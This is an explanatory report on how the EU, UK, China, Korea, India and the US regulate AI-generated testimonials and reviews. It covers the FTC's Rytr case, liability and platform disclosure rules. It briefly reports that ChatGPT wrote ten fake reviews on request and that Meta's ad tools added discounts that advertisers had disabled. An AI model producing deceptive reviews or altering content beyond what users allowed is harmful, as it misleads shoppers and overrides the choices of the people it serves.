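The European Commission listed 266 signatories on 18 November 2026, of which 103 had signed the section for providers and 219 the section for deployers. They include Google, Meta and OpenAI, the avatar company Synthesia, and several offices of the advertising group McCann. Resemble AI and Lufthansa, one of the brands in Resemble AI's search of Meta's archive, have also signed. The list records commitments and does not show how many of the signatories' advertisements carry labels.

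### The EU's ban on fake reviews

The EU's consumer rules are much older than its AI rules. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 prohibits misleading advertising and contains a list of practices that are always unfair, so that an authority need not prove that they affected anyone's purchase. Amendments that took effect in May 2022 added two bans on reviews to the list:

- A trader may not submit false consumer reviews or endorsements, commission someone else to do so, or misrepresent reviews in order to promote products.
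- A trader may not claim that reviews come from people who bought or used the product without taking reasonable and proportionate steps to check.

The first ban covers the generated customer in Case 4, as does an older entry on the list that prohibits a trader from falsely representing itself as a consumer. A shop breaks the second ban if it heads its review page "from real customers" but never checks whether they are, even if every reviewer is real.

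A trader that shows consumer reviews must also tell shoppers whether and how it makes sure that the reviewers bought or used the product. This rule covers the checking of reviews and doesn't require traders to disclose the use of AI. Shoppers learn more from this disclosure about whether a reviewer used the product than they would from an "AI-generated" label.

The bans apply to traders, so Ana does not break them by posting the invented half-marathon in Case 3. Her polished notes in Case 2 are lawful because they are based on a real customer's experience. A trader who buys her invented story or uses it in an advertisement is more likely to break the bans.

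The Directive covers avatars. Under the Commission's guidance on the Directive, influencers can be natural persons or virtual entities, as Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation* explains, and hidden advertising counts as misleading. Melanskia's videos could be unlawful both because they hide that a seller runs the account and because they make health claims the seller can't support. An AI label would fix neither problem, and under the guidelines on Article 50, labelling a deepfake does not make misleading advertising lawful.

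Enforcement has been weak. Euroconsumers (2025), a group of national consumer organisations, gave two examples in its response to a consultation on new consumer rules. Its Spanish member, OCU, analysed 6.5 million reviews on Amazon, TripAdvisor and Booking.com and concluded that up to 8.5% were fake. OCU gave the findings to the Spanish authority, which did not act on them. Its Italian member, Altroconsumo, complained to the authorities about influencers who promoted diet pills and teas without disclosure, and never received a response. Euroconsumers campaigns for stricter enforcement and chose examples that support its case, but they show that a clear ban may have little effect on its own.

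### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a regulation that would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive and apply directly in every member state. It would keep the existing list of banned practices. The proposal is not yet law because the European Parliament and the Council still have to take their positions.

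The part most relevant to testimonials is Article 11, which would require influencers to disclose their commercial intent in every communication, using the words "advertisement" or "commercial collaboration", according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). Brands would have to make sure that the influencers they pay comply. Because disclosure of AI origin falls under the AI Act instead, a paid synthetic influencer would need two notices.

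It is less clear whether Article 11 would cover a seller's own avatar. The proposal defines influencer marketing as traders using "their popularity among their audience" to promote products in exchange for payment. Nobody pays the owner of Modern Antidote to promote his own supplement, so Melanskia might fall outside the definition. The general ban on hidden advertising would still apply.

The proposal's larger effect may be on enforcement. The Commission could investigate some infringements itself, which it cannot do under a directive, and fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover. The rules would apply 12 months after entering into force. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) welcome many of the proposal's ideas but leave open whether the proposal can protect consumers who deal with AI agents.

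### The United Kingdom

The UK left the EU before the EU's bans on fake reviews took effect, and passed its own in the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024. Since April 2025, traders may not submit or commission a fake consumer review, or one that hides that the reviewer received an incentive. They also may not sell services that provide such reviews. The Act defines a fake review as one that purports to be based on a person's genuine experience but is not. This definition is close to the distinction between experience and wording, because Ana's polished notes are based on her genuine experience and the generated customer's review is not based on anyone's.

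Businesses that publish reviews must also take reasonable and proportionate steps to prevent and remove fake ones. In the United States, a shop is not liable merely for hosting Ana's invented heel recovery. In the UK, it would not automatically be liable either, but it would need a reasonable system for finding fakes. Ana bought the shoes and likes them, but the wet trail and the half-marathon are not based on her experience, so her review is at least partly fake.

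The Competition and Markets Authority can decide without going to court that a company has broken these rules, and can fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

UK advertisements must also follow the code written by the Committee of Advertising Practice and enforced by the Advertising Standards Authority. The code requires marketers to hold documentary evidence that a testimonial is genuine, and contact details for the person who gave it, unless the testimonial is obviously fictitious. A seller can't meet this requirement for an invented customer. Case 6 satisfies the rule if viewers can plainly see that the character is fictional.

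The code does not impose a general requirement on advertisers to disclose their use of AI. The Committee advises them to consider whether the audience is likely to be misled without a disclosure, and whether a disclosure would clarify or contradict the advertisement's message. The second question resembles the US National Advertising Division's view that a notice does not make a false claim acceptable, so a synthetic performer's "I ran in these for a month" would probably need rewriting even with a label.

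### China

China has the broadest labelling rules of the countries compared here. Its Measures for Labeling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, in effect since 1 September 2025, cover text as well as images, audio and video. Providers must visibly label the output of services that could confuse the public, including chatbots and writing tools that generate or edit text as a person would. They must also put a hidden label in the file's metadata.

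Users have duties too. Anyone who posts AI-generated content online must declare it and use the platform's labelling function, and nobody may maliciously remove or forge a label. The platform then checks the post:

1. If the metadata shows that AI generated the content, the platform labels it as AI-generated.
2. If the metadata shows nothing but the user declares AI use, the platform labels it as possibly AI-generated.
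3. If there is neither metadata nor a declaration but the platform detects signs of AI, it labels the content as suspected to be AI-generated.

Under these rules, Ana in Case 2 would probably have to declare her polished notes, whereas the EU excludes her as a private person. The coach in Case 7 would have to declare AI use if she posted her profile on a platform. A user can ask a provider for output without a visible label, but the provider must first explain the user's duty to label it and must keep a record for at least six months.

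The same rules apply to advertisements. Under additional rules for live-stream shopping that took effect in February 2026, sellers who use AI-generated presenters must keep telling viewers that the person on screen is generated.

China's competition law also prohibits false or misleading claims about customer reviews, and its Advertising Law prohibits endorsers from recommending products they haven't used. That law defines an endorser as a person or organisation, so it is doubtful whether an avatar counts. The US definition left a similar gap until the FTC broadened the definition in 2023.

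### South Korea and India

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Companies that offer generative AI services must tell users in advance that the service uses generative AI and indicate that AI generated the output. If the output is sound, images or video that people would find hard to tell from reality, the notice must be clear enough for them to recognise it. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government promised a grace period of at least a year.

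The Act's duties fall on businesses that develop AI or provide products and services based on it. An advertiser that only uses a video generator to make an advertisement generally counts as a user and has no duty to label the result. In December 2025, after a wave of advertisements in which fabricated experts and copied celebrities promoted food and medicines, the government announced that it would change the law to require people who make or post AI-generated advertisements to label them.

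India changed its rules for online platforms in February 2026 to cover "synthetically generated information", which means audio, images and video that depict a person or event in a way that people are likely to find indistinguishable from reality. Companies whose tools create such content must label it prominently and attach a permanent identifier where technically feasible. Large social media platforms must ask users whether a post is synthetic, use technical means to check the answer, and label the post if it is.

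India's definition excludes text, so an AI-written review needs no label there. The EU doesn't require a visible label for one either. India's definition also excludes routine editing done in good faith, but it covers a realistic video of an AI-generated customer praising a shoe, whether or not an advertiser posted it.

Indian consumer law covers more of what the labelling rules miss. Guidelines issued in 2022 require endorsements to reflect the endorser's genuine opinion and to be based on adequate information about the product or experience with it. The Advertising Standards Council of India, an industry body, also expects virtual influencers to disclose that consumers are not interacting with a real person.

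### Rules about AI origin and rules about deception

Some of these laws apply because AI generated the content (origin-based rules), and others apply because the content misleads people (deception-based rules). The table shows how two origin-based rules and one group of deception-based rules apply to the seven cases.

| Case | EU AI Act: must readers see a label? | China: must readers see a label? | EU and UK consumer law |
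|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Ana's own review | No | No | Lawful |
| 2. Polished notes | No | Probably | Lawful |
| 3. Expanded "five stars" | No | Yes | Ana is not a trader; a UK shop must take reasonable steps against fake reviews |
| 4. Generated customer | On a realistic photograph, but not usually on the text | Yes | Banned |
| 5. Synthetic performer, real reviews | Yes | Yes | Unlawful if viewers are misled in a way that matters to them |
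| 6. Openly artificial character | Yes, if viewers might take her for real | Yes | Lawful if viewers understand that she is fictional |
| 7. Coach's profile | No, unless it makes claims on subjects such as health | Probably, on a platform | Lawful if the facts are true |

The AI Act does not require visible labels on two of the most misleading items in the table, the invented heel recovery in Case 3 and the generated customer's written review in Case 4. It does require one for the synthetic performer who speaks real customers' words, although her praise is genuine. This is because the Act is stricter about faces and voices than about words, which are mostly what shoppers rely on when they read reviews.

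China's rules cover almost all AI-written text, but they require the same notice on Ana's account of her month of running as on a testimonial from an invented customer. They do not cover fake testimonials written by people.

Suppose that a shop has 1,000 reviews, of which 100 are fake. AI wrote 40 of the fakes and people wrote 60. AI also polished 60 honest reviews. If everyone obeyed each rule, the results would be:

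| | Labels on all AI-written or AI-polished text | Ban on fake reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Fake reviews left without a label | 60 | 0 |
| Fake reviews left with a label | 40 | 0 |
| Honest reviews with a label | 60 | 0 |

Most labels would be on honest reviews, and most fake reviews would have no label. The ban does better in every row, but only because the example assumes that everyone obeys it.

Deception-based rules also have gaps. They do not require a notice to viewers in Case 6 if the character is plainly fictional, and they do not require the coach in Case 7 to tell clients that a language model produced the warm tone of her page. Anyone who thinks people have a right to know when they are reading AI text will count both as failures, along with Case 2. The lack of disclosure in Case 2, and most of it in Case 7, will seem harmless to someone who cares only whether customers end up buying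 the wrong thing.

The main argument for origin-based rules is that they are easier to enforce. To punish a fake review, an authority has to show that the reviewer didn't exist or never used the product, and the records that would prove it may be in another country. Under a labelling rule for videos of synthetic performers, it has to show only that AI generated the video and that the notice was missing, and the advertiser's own production files could prove both.

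This advantage mostly disappears with text. Detectors are unreliable on a 30-word review, people can't recognise AI wording, and a person can retype a generated paragraph without its hidden mark. A rule requiring labels on written testimonials would therefore be about as hard to enforce as the ban on fake ones.

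## Who is responsible when an AI-written testimonial misleads?

In the United States, legal responsibility for a misleading testimonial falls mainly on the businesses that wrote it, bought it or used it in advertising. The company that sold the AI tool and the platform that displayed the testimonial usually face much less legal risk.

Suppose the shoe company hires an advertising agency. A copywriter there types the shoe's name into an AI review tool, which writes: "My heel hurt for a year. After a month in these, the pain was gone." The agency pays Leo, a running influencer who has never worn the shoes, to say this on camera. The company approves the video, and a social media platform shows it as an ad.

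| Party | What it knew | What it could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Tool maker | That its tool invents details when users supply few, but not who would publish them | Made the tool ask for facts, or limited the number of reviews per product |
| Agency and its copywriter | That no customer had said this | Found a real customer |
| Shoe company | That Leo was reading a script, but perhaps not that he had never worn the shoes | Asked him, or checked whether anyone had sent him a pair |
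| Leo | That he had never worn the shoes | Refused |
| Platform | Who paid for the ad, and perhaps that AI made part of it | Asked for evidence, or removed the ad after a complaint |

The tool maker knows least about any one testimonial, but a change to its product would affect every testimonial its customers write. This is why the FTC was divided over its case against Rytr, the most important case on tool makers.

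### The case against Rytr

Rytr sells an AI writing assistant with more than 40 uses, from emails to social media ads. One of them, "Testimonial & Review", generated a detailed review after a user chose a language and a tone and typed as little as a product name.

The FTC announced its complaint against Rytr in September 2024, after a 3–2 vote. It alleged that Rytr's tool filled reviews with specific details unrelated to what the user had typed, and that some subscribers had generated tens of thousands of reviews, according to Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation*. The agency accused Rytr of two violations of Section 5 of the FTC Act: giving its customers the means to deceive people, and unfairness, on the grounds that the tool had almost no legitimate use.

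Rytr settled, agreeing not to offer any service dedicated to or promoted for generating reviews or testimonials, though it could keep selling its other writing tools. The FTC made the order final in December 2024.

Commissioners Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak dissented both times. They argued that a customer could use the tool to draft an honest review, and that the FTC hadn't alleged that anyone had posted a draft online. Ferguson warned that the case risked "strangling a potentially revolutionary technology in its cradle". Holyoak wrote that unfairness requires proof of harm, not speculation.

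In January 2025 President Trump signed an executive order on removing barriers to AI innovation. In its AI Action Plan that July, his administration told the FTC to review its past orders and seek to change or cancel any that unduly burdened AI innovation. By December the five-member Commission had only two members, including Ferguson, its chairman. On 22 December they set aside the Rytr order with the company's consent. Hogan Lovells notes that in 25 years the FTC had reopened an order on its own initiative only a handful of times, nearly always to modify it.

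The two commissioners found that the complaint had not described a violation of the FTC Act, and that the order therefore burdened AI innovation without protecting anyone. No court has ruled on either view of Rytr, so a future Commission could return to the earlier one.

### When is it illegal to supply the means of deception?

A business can break the FTC Act by putting the means of misleading the public into other people's hands. In the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, the commissioners listed at least three situations in which this theory may apply:

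- A supplier gives sellers deceptive marketing material, which they use to deceive consumers.
- A supplier sells a product or service that is inherently deceptive.
- A supplier knows, or has reason to know, that its customer will use the product to break the law.

The commissioners decided that Rytr fitted none of them. On marketing material, they wrote that Rytr's customers might have used the tool to produce false reviews, but that Rytr itself had not produced any. Ferguson had argued that the FTC's theory would equally condemn the makers of pencils, paper and printers. The comparison overlooks an important difference, because Rytr, unlike a pencil, can invent details such as a healed heel when a copywriter types only the name of the shoe.

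Consumer Reports (2024), a consumer organisation, had supported the original settlement. It compared the tool to the punch cards in a 1951 case, which people could reasonably use only for illegal gambling. To turn Rytr's text into an honest review, a customer would have to delete most of the invented details and add her own, so the tool would save her little work. The commissioners pointed out in 2025 that the complaint itself had described a legitimate use, creating a first draft for the customer to edit.

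Consumer Reports found no sign that Rytr had presented the reviews as drafts. Rytr's website advertised "four easy steps" that did not include editing. The experiments by Röttger and colleagues also suggest that few people would have edited much, since the participants left most AI paragraphs unchanged, even when the model had invented all the reasons. But a tool that some customers use honestly is not inherently deceptive in the way the punch cards were, so the commissioners have the better argument on this point.

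Their argument is weaker on what Rytr had reason to know. They accepted that its records showed some users generating hundreds or thousands of reviews, but objected that the FTC had not alleged that Rytr knew these were published or used illegally. Consumer Reports pointed to one customer who had generated thousands of reviews for a business whose name appeared in the customer's email address, and it is hard to think of an honest reason for doing that.

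The two sides also used different tests. Consumer Reports quoted an older FTC decision, which requires only that a supplier have reason to know "that consumers may possibly be deceived". The commissioners asked whether Rytr had reason to know that its customers *would* use the tool to break the law. Rytr would probably fail the older test. Under the commissioners' test, the outcome depends on whether a company has to draw obvious conclusions from its own records.

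### Was the tool unfair?

A practice is unfair under the FTC Act if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. The commissioners found that the complaint did not show a likely injury. They also saw no evidence for the claim that the tool had almost no legitimate use, and treated the speed and ease of producing a review as a benefit to consumers.

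In reply to the dissents, Consumer Reports argued in 2024 that the FTC Act covers likely harm, so the agency did not have to prove that anyone had posted a review. It added that buyers could not avoid the harm because they could not tell that the reviews were fake. It also cited the FTC's successful case against Qchex, a service that let customers create cheques on any bank account without checking that they controlled it. Qchex did not steal any money, but it failed to prevent an obvious misuse.

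The comparison is helpful, though a forged cheque takes money from an identifiable victim, while the harm from a fake review is spread over many buyers and is difficult to measure. Consumer Reports did not argue that a company is responsible for every misuse of its product. In its view, the FTC should act only when a company neglects a safeguard that would have been worth the cost:

cost of the safeguard + value of the honest uses it prevents < harm it prevents

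One such safeguard would have been a limit on the number of reviews each account could generate per product. If Rytr had set the limit at five, an honest customer reviewing a pair of shoes once would have been unaffected, while a seller who wanted 1,000 reviews of those shoes would have needed 200 accounts. Consumer Reports noted that Rytr had set no limit.

Smith, writing for Truth in Advertising, called the dissenters' points "worthy of consideration" but not a reason for regulators to give up. She argued that misuse of Rytr was not just theoretical, because people bought the tool precisely to fabricate reviews that sounded genuine.

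General-purpose chatbots make responsibility harder to assign. ChatGPT wrote ten fake five-star reviews of a Ukrainian restaurant in Washington when Consumer Reports asked it to. Consumer Reports thought OpenAI should take some steps to prevent this, but accepted that a chatbot has many more honest uses and that its maker cannot easily anticipate every abuse. Chatbots also weaken the practical case for the Rytr ban, since a seller who could no longer use Rytr could have asked a chatbot instead.

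The 2025 order concerns only Section 5. The FTC's separate rule against creating or selling fake reviews was not yet in force when the agency sued Rytr, and nobody seems to have tested whether a tool maker "creates" the reviews its software writes.

### The agency, the advertiser and the endorser

According to FTC staff, advertising agencies, public relations firms and review brokers can all be liable under the FTC's rule. In the shoe example, the agency wrote the false testimonial, so the FTC wouldn't have to prove that the agency knew it was false. The shoe company only spread the testimonial, so the FTC would have to show that the company knew or should have known it was false.

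Hiring an agency therefore gives the advertiser only a little protection. A company that hires influencers has to look for warning signs, and staff give the example of someone who provides a testimonial and only then asks for the product. If the company has never sent Leo any shoes and he has never ordered a pair, it should question his claim to have run in them for a month.

Outsourcing affects responsibility for the EU's labelling duty more than responsibility for misleading advertising. *AI disclosure label* (Rijo, 2026) reports that a guide by the advertising association IAB Austria found that the agency, not its client, usually carries the labelling duty. The Danish companies that blamed outside agencies for their AI-generated customers might therefore have a good defence if a label was missing. They would have a much weaker defence against a complaint about misleading advertising, because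 the ads promoted their own services.

Leo is liable too, because he sells testimonials and lied about having used the product. If the agency replaces him with a synthetic performer, there is no performer who could refuse to read the script, and the FTC has one fewer person to hold responsible.

The advertiser's responsibility is less clear if it only sends out free products and doesn't ask for anything. The National Advertising Division considered this in a case described by Mondaq. Charlotte Tilbury had complained about a TikTok video in which Aleksandra Sosfa, a beauty influencer, called a Huda Beauty setting spray "the strongest setting spray ever" and showed it outlasting a Charlotte Tilbury product. Huda replied that it had no contract with Sosfa and had not paid her for the video. But it had sent her free products from time to time, including this spray.

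The NAD decided that Huda had to make a good-faith attempt to have the video taken down because it had an existing relationship with Sosfa. Charlotte Tilbury's complaint had also notified Huda that Sosfa's claims might be unsupported, which was the NAD's second reason. Huda had reposted the video on its own channels too, though it removed those copies before the case began.

By the same reasoning, a shoe company that sends free pairs to 100 runners is not automatically responsible for everything they post. If one of them posts an AI-generated account of a marathon she never ran and a competitor points this out, the company should ask her to remove the post. If the company reposts her video, it is using her claim in its own advertising. The NAD's decisions are not law, but under the FTC's Endorsement Guides, advertisers should similarly instruct their endorsers, monitor them and act when they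 break the rules.

### Why customers and review pages are exempt

Ana doesn't break the FTC's rule in Case 3 because the rule's provisions about what reviews say apply only to businesses. Even a customer who accepts money for a five-star review doesn't violate the rule, although the company that pays her does. Exempting customers from these provisions also helps shoppers, who would lose many honest reviews if a careless sentence could bring the reviewer a federal penalty.

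The rule also exempts a shop that only hosts reviews, even if it calculates an average star rating, but not one that features a review in its marketing. One reason for the distinction is that a shop with 40,000 reviews cannot easily check every reviewer's claims, but it can ask the one customer whose story it wants on its home page. Shoppers can also usually see complaints among hosted reviews, while an advertiser selects the favorable ones.

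The distinction becomes harder to apply when a shop uses AI to summarise its reviews. If the summary includes the claim that "customers report relief from heel pain", and the only such report is Ana's, the shop has published a false claim in its own words. The exemption for hosting doesn't obviously cover such summaries, and FTC staff have not addressed them.

### What platforms owe under US and EU law

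In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 generally prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what other people post. Courts have applied this to paid ads as well as ordinary posts. A platform that shows Leo's video is therefore usually not liable for what he says in it.

Section 230 immunity does not cover content that the platform helped to create. Consumer Reports cites the FTC's case over LeanSpa, a weight-loss supplement that marketers promoted on fake news sites. In 2016 a federal appeals court denied immunity to the operator of the marketing network and held it responsible because it had helped develop the deceptive pages. Platforms can also be liable for breaking their own promises. In *Calise v. Meta* (2024), another appeals court let users pursue a claim that Meta had broken its contract with them by failing to act against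 scam ads.

Platforms now supply some ad content themselves. TikTok offers advertisers a library of AI avatars, and Meta's tools rewrite and illustrate ads. *Meta's AI ads included unapproved discounts* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that Meta's tools posted discount offers even when advertisers had turned promotions off. If such a tool added a false testimonial, the platform would struggle to argue that somebody else had provided it, though the courts do not seem to have settled this.

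Meta has tried to settle responsibility by contract. According to *Meta makes advertisers solely responsible for its AI ad edits* (Rijo, 2026), Meta's commercial terms make advertisers "solely responsible" from 30 October 2026 for whatever its AI features create or change, including features that Meta switches on itself. Under earlier wording, advertisers were responsible when they chose to use the tools. At least one agency has pulled running ads to remove changes it did not want.

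Meta's terms affect who pays when Meta and an advertiser disagree, but they do not bind the FTC or a misled buyer. In New York, it is possible that neither company would owe a fine if Meta's software added a computer-generated runner to a shoe company's ad without the shoe company noticing. The shoe company would lack the actual knowledge that New York's act requires, and Meta, which has no interest in the shoes, might argue that it only carried the ad.

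The EU's Digital Services Act gives platforms more limited protection. A platform is not liable for illegal content it doesn't know about, but it must act quickly once it learns of it and give people an easy way to report it. The largest platforms must also assess and reduce the risks their services create. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide turnover.

In December 2026 the EU preliminarily found that Meta had not done enough to stop scam ads made with AI on Facebook and Instagram, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in AIAIAI.FYI's *EU preliminary findings say Meta failed to curb AI-generated ad scams* (2026). The finding could lead to a fine, but Meta can still contest it.

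### The platforms' own disclosure rules

Platforms have added disclosure rules of their own, partly to help advertisers comply with the new laws. In 2026 the main ones were:

| Platform | What needs disclosure | Where people see it |
|---|---|---|
| Google Ads | AI-made or AI-edited ads, where local law requires it | In a panel behind the ad's menu, and on the ad itself in some places |
| Meta ads | Ads that AI created or significantly edited | In a panel behind the ad's menu, with regional differences |
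| Facebook and Instagram posts | Realistic AI-generated images, video and audio | On the post, or on the profile if it features an AI-generated person |
| TikTok | Realistic AI-generated images, video and audio | On the post |
| Microsoft Advertising | Synthetic content in ads | Depends on the ad |

Google "permits" AI labels and gives advertisers a setting for adding them, but warns that using it does not guarantee compliance with the law (*Updates to AI labeling requirements (July 2026)*, 2026). It adds a disclosure automatically only when an advertiser uses Google's own generative tools (Sharma, *Expanding AI transparency in ads*, 2026). This policy is milder than the new requirement for advertisers described in Search Engine Journal's *Google Ads Now Requires Disclosure Labels On AI-Generated Content*.

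Google first listed the EU, India and New York as places that require disclosure. In November it added California, South Korea and Vietnam, according to *Google Ads Expands AI Content Label Disclosure* (Schwartz, 2026). Search Engine Journal pointed out that the people running a campaign may not know whether those who made its pictures used AI. In two of Google's systems for managing ads by software, an advertiser that has declared whether an ad is synthetic cannot reset the field to blank. That record could later help an authority prove what the advertiser knew.

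Meta made its AI label harder to find for some ads. In *Expanding GenAI Transparency for Meta's Ads Products* (Pavón, 2025), the company promised that ads with a photorealistic person generated by its AI tools would carry the label beside the word "Sponsored", not behind a menu. In a June 2026 update to the same page, Meta moved "AI info" labels to the "About this ad" section of the three-dot menu and did not repeat the promise about people.

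A viewer now has to open the menu, choose "About this ad" and then tap the label. Jon Loomer predicts in *AI Disclosure Checkbox, ChatGPT Attribution, and More*, a blog post for advertisers, that "No one will go through those steps". The FTC does not consider a disclosure in a company insider's review clear and conspicuous if people have to click on something to see it. That standard does not govern AI labels, but Google's and Meta's panels would both fail it. New York requires a conspicuous notice in the ad, so an advertiser there would be unwise to rely on either panel alone.

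Rules for ordinary posts have become stricter. On 2 December 2026, Meta announced that it would limit the reach of unlabelled realistic AI-generated images, video and audio, and stop recommending accounts that repeatedly omit labels (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content*). Creators can restore a post's reach by labelling it or asking for a review. When Instagram introduced its "AI creator" label in May, it said the label would not affect distribution (MediaPost, *Instagram Limits Reach For Creator Profiles Without 'AI-Generated' Label*). The new penalties could partly offset the loss of trust that comes with disclosing AI use, if Meta detects unlabelled content.

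TikTok Shop bans all AI-generated content from live streams, according to Gamble's *Instagram Updates Its AI-Generated Profile Label and Limits Recommendations for Undisclosed Profiles*. Microsoft requires advertisers to disclose synthetic content and preserve provenance data, according to Adegbola's *Microsoft Advertising sets rules for AI-generated ads* (2026).

The Associated Press reported in 2024 that Amazon and Trustpilot would allow AI-assisted reviews that reflected a customer's genuine experience, while Yelp expected reviewers to write their own text. Amazon's rule would allow Ana's polished notes in Case 2 and prohibit her invented half-marathon in Case 3. It is the better rule for shoppers, although Amazon can check whether she bought the shoes much more easily than how far she ran in them.

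There is little evidence that platforms enforce their disclosure rules well. The Meta ads that Resemble AI flagged almost never mentioned AI in their text, and none of the files it checked for provenance metadata had any. Meta relies on such signals to recognise ads made with other companies' tools, so it will miss many of them unless the files had metadata when uploaded and Meta removed it after reading it. An advertiser who wants to hide that a customer is synthetic can also strip the metadata before uploading the video.

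### Who should answer for Cases 3 and 4?

People who disagree about responsibility usually rely on one of three principles: the responsible person is whoever profited, whoever knew, or whoever could most easily have prevented the harm. These principles lead to different answers about Ana's invented heel recovery and the seller's generated customer.

| Question | Case 3: Ana's expanded "five stars" | Case 4: the generated customer |
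|---|---|---|
| Who profits? | The shop, and the tool maker if Ana pays for the tool | The seller, the tool maker and any platform that sells it advertising |
| Who knew that the story was false? | Ana, if she read it | The seller |
| Who could prevent it most cheaply? | Ana for her own review, the tool maker for many reviews | The seller |

In Case 3, making the shop pay because it profits would be a poor rule. The shop earns money from Ana's review but has no way to know about her heel, so its safest response would be to delete any review it couldn't verify, including truthful complaints. Making Ana pay because she knew about her heel would be fairer in principle, but she gained almost nothing and may have posted the text without reading it closely.

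The tool maker could prevent the most harm. If 10,000 people used the tool as Ana did and each spent one minute checking for invented events, they would spend about 167 hours in total, and many wouldn't bother. The maker could instead change the tool once so that it prompted users with "How far have you run in them?" and left out anything they hadn't mentioned. Under current US law, nobody is liable for Case 3 unless the shop buys the review or advertises with it, so the maker has little legal reason to make this change.

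A duty on tool makers would still have limits, because a chatbot can't always tell why someone is asking for a testimonial. A novelist, for example, may want one from an invented runner with a sore heel. The duty makes most sense when a company sells a product specifically for writing reviews, as Rytr did.

Under all three principles, the seller is the first to be held responsible in Case 4. The principles give different answers only if authorities can't reach the seller or the seller can't pay. There is then a case for holding the platform responsible, because it took money for the ad and knows who paid. Before anyone complains, though, the platform may know no more about the customer than a viewer does. Once someone reports her as fake, it can ask the seller for her name and order number, which an honest seller could supply in minutes. A platform that ignores the report and keeps taking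 the seller's money has a much weaker excuse.

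## What labelling rules would work in practice?

Regulators writing a labelling rule have to decide what triggers the label, how much AI use counts, what the label says, where it appears, who applies it and how to check compliance. These choices depend on one another. A clearly worded label on an AI-generated runner does little good if viewers have to open a menu to read it. If nobody can tell which text AI wrote, even a strict duty to label it achieves little.

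| Choice | Loosest option | Strictest option |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Only AI use that could mislead a buyer | Any AI use |
| Amount of AI use | A wholly invented person or story | A corrected spelling |
| Wording | A small icon | A sentence explaining what AI did |
| Placement | Behind a menu | On screen throughout |
| Who applies it | The person who posts | The platform or AI tool, automatically |
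| Checking | Trust in the poster | Software, production files or customer records |

### What should trigger a label?

*Unspectacular Feed* distinguishes process-based labels, which describe how someone made the content, from harm-based labels, which warn that it might mislead. New York's law has a process-based trigger, since an advertiser must disclose a synthetic performer even if nobody is deceived.

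The Interactive Advertising Bureau, a US trade association for digital advertising, takes an approach closer to the harm-based one. It published a voluntary framework in January 2026 and revised it in August. In the January version, IAB (2026) recommends a label only when AI could mislead a reasonable consumer about what is authentic, factual or human-made. Under that test, a furniture shop should label pictures of a sofa generated from a prompt, but a supplement company doesn't need to label a photograph of its real bottle placed in an AI-generated gym.

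The August version of the IAB framework uses three questions, according to PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site. Could a consumer be wrong about the ad's origin or authenticity? Does the AI affect product claims or "social proof", meaning evidence that other people like the product, in a way that influences purchases? Does the use of AI go beyond what people expect of ordinary advertising production? An invented customer's review seems to meet all three tests, but the framework generally exempts text. The IAB reasons that false claims are already illegal and that a label wouldn't make them acceptable.

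The IAB also exempts some digital replicas from labelling. If Ana let the shoe company generate a video of her endorsing the shoes, the framework would not require a label, because viewers understand that an endorsement is commercial. It would require one if the video showed her winning a race she never entered. The EU requires a label in both cases, and the IAB tells advertisers there to follow the stricter rule.

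Caroline Giegerich, who led the IAB's work, told AdExchanger that labelling every AI-made ad would overwhelm consumers, and that they would give each label less weight. She pointed out that advertisers don't label Photoshop filters, or the glue that stands in for milk in cereal ads. The worry is reasonable, but the IAB represents companies that may lose clicks when they disclose AI use.

For written testimonials, labelling rules would work better if they depended on whether the final text contains any event, or any strength of opinion, that the customer did not supply, rather than on the share of words that AI wrote. A tool could rewrite every sentence of a customer's notes without adding a fact, or it could distort the customer's opinion by changing the single word "fine" to "incredible".

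### Where does the notice have to appear?

The FTC's rule on reviews requires company insiders' disclosures to be "clear and conspicuous", which includes being "unavoidable". FTC staff say a notice in the first line of a written review meets this standard. "#Ad" could work at the start of a text-only post but may be too easy to miss in a video. A platform's built-in disclosure tool doesn't guarantee compliance, because its notices may be too brief, too small or too faint.

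The same test would suit AI labels because it depends on what readers can see. An advertiser couldn't pass it by pointing to a notice that was only technically available.

The EU's Code of Practice, published by the European Commission, applies a similar idea to deepfakes. The label must be there by the time people first encounter the content, and they must be able to recognise it immediately, without clicking or paying sustained attention. It normally has to appear on the content itself, for example in the top right corner of a video. Because people share clips, the label should also reappear at regular intervals where possible, and always after an interruption such as an advertising break. Audio needs a spoken notice at the start.

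The IAB's framework is stricter about video avatars. The notice must appear on the first frame and stay visible while the avatar is in use. An audio notice must be repeated at least once if the ad lasts more than 60 seconds.

### Which words and icons do people understand?

The main element of the EU's label is the acronym "AI" in capital letters. The European Commission provides three free icons: "AI" with the word "generated", "AI" with the word "modified", and "AI" alone. Advertisers may design an equivalent.

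The Code's drafters had several label designs tested in a number of EU countries. People noticed all of them easily, but the versions with a word such as "modified" were significantly more noticeable and clearer. Participants said explicit text left them less unsure about what they were looking at. The Code gives no figures for these differences.

This result counts against the IAB's latest choice of label. In January the IAB recommended plain text, or an icon if text would seriously weaken the ad. By August it accepted either the text "AI-generated" or a single-colour sparkle symbol. The sparkle is free to use and fits anywhere, but a viewer who doesn't know the convention can't tell from it that the runner in the ad isn't a real person.

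None of the EU's icons shows shoppers whether the person speaking is a customer. Under the Code, the label is meant to indicate the artificial origin of content, not its trustworthiness.

Adding a reason to the label may change how people react. *Unspectacular Feed* describes a study by Li and Lu, in which people responded better to AI-generated news images when the notice gave protecting someone's privacy as the reason than when it gave saving money or no reason. They still trusted the organisation less than when it used photographs. A shoe company could truthfully explain that it used a synthetic performer because its customers did not want to appear on camera. But advertisers would soon learn which reason sounds best, and viewers couldn't check whether it was true.

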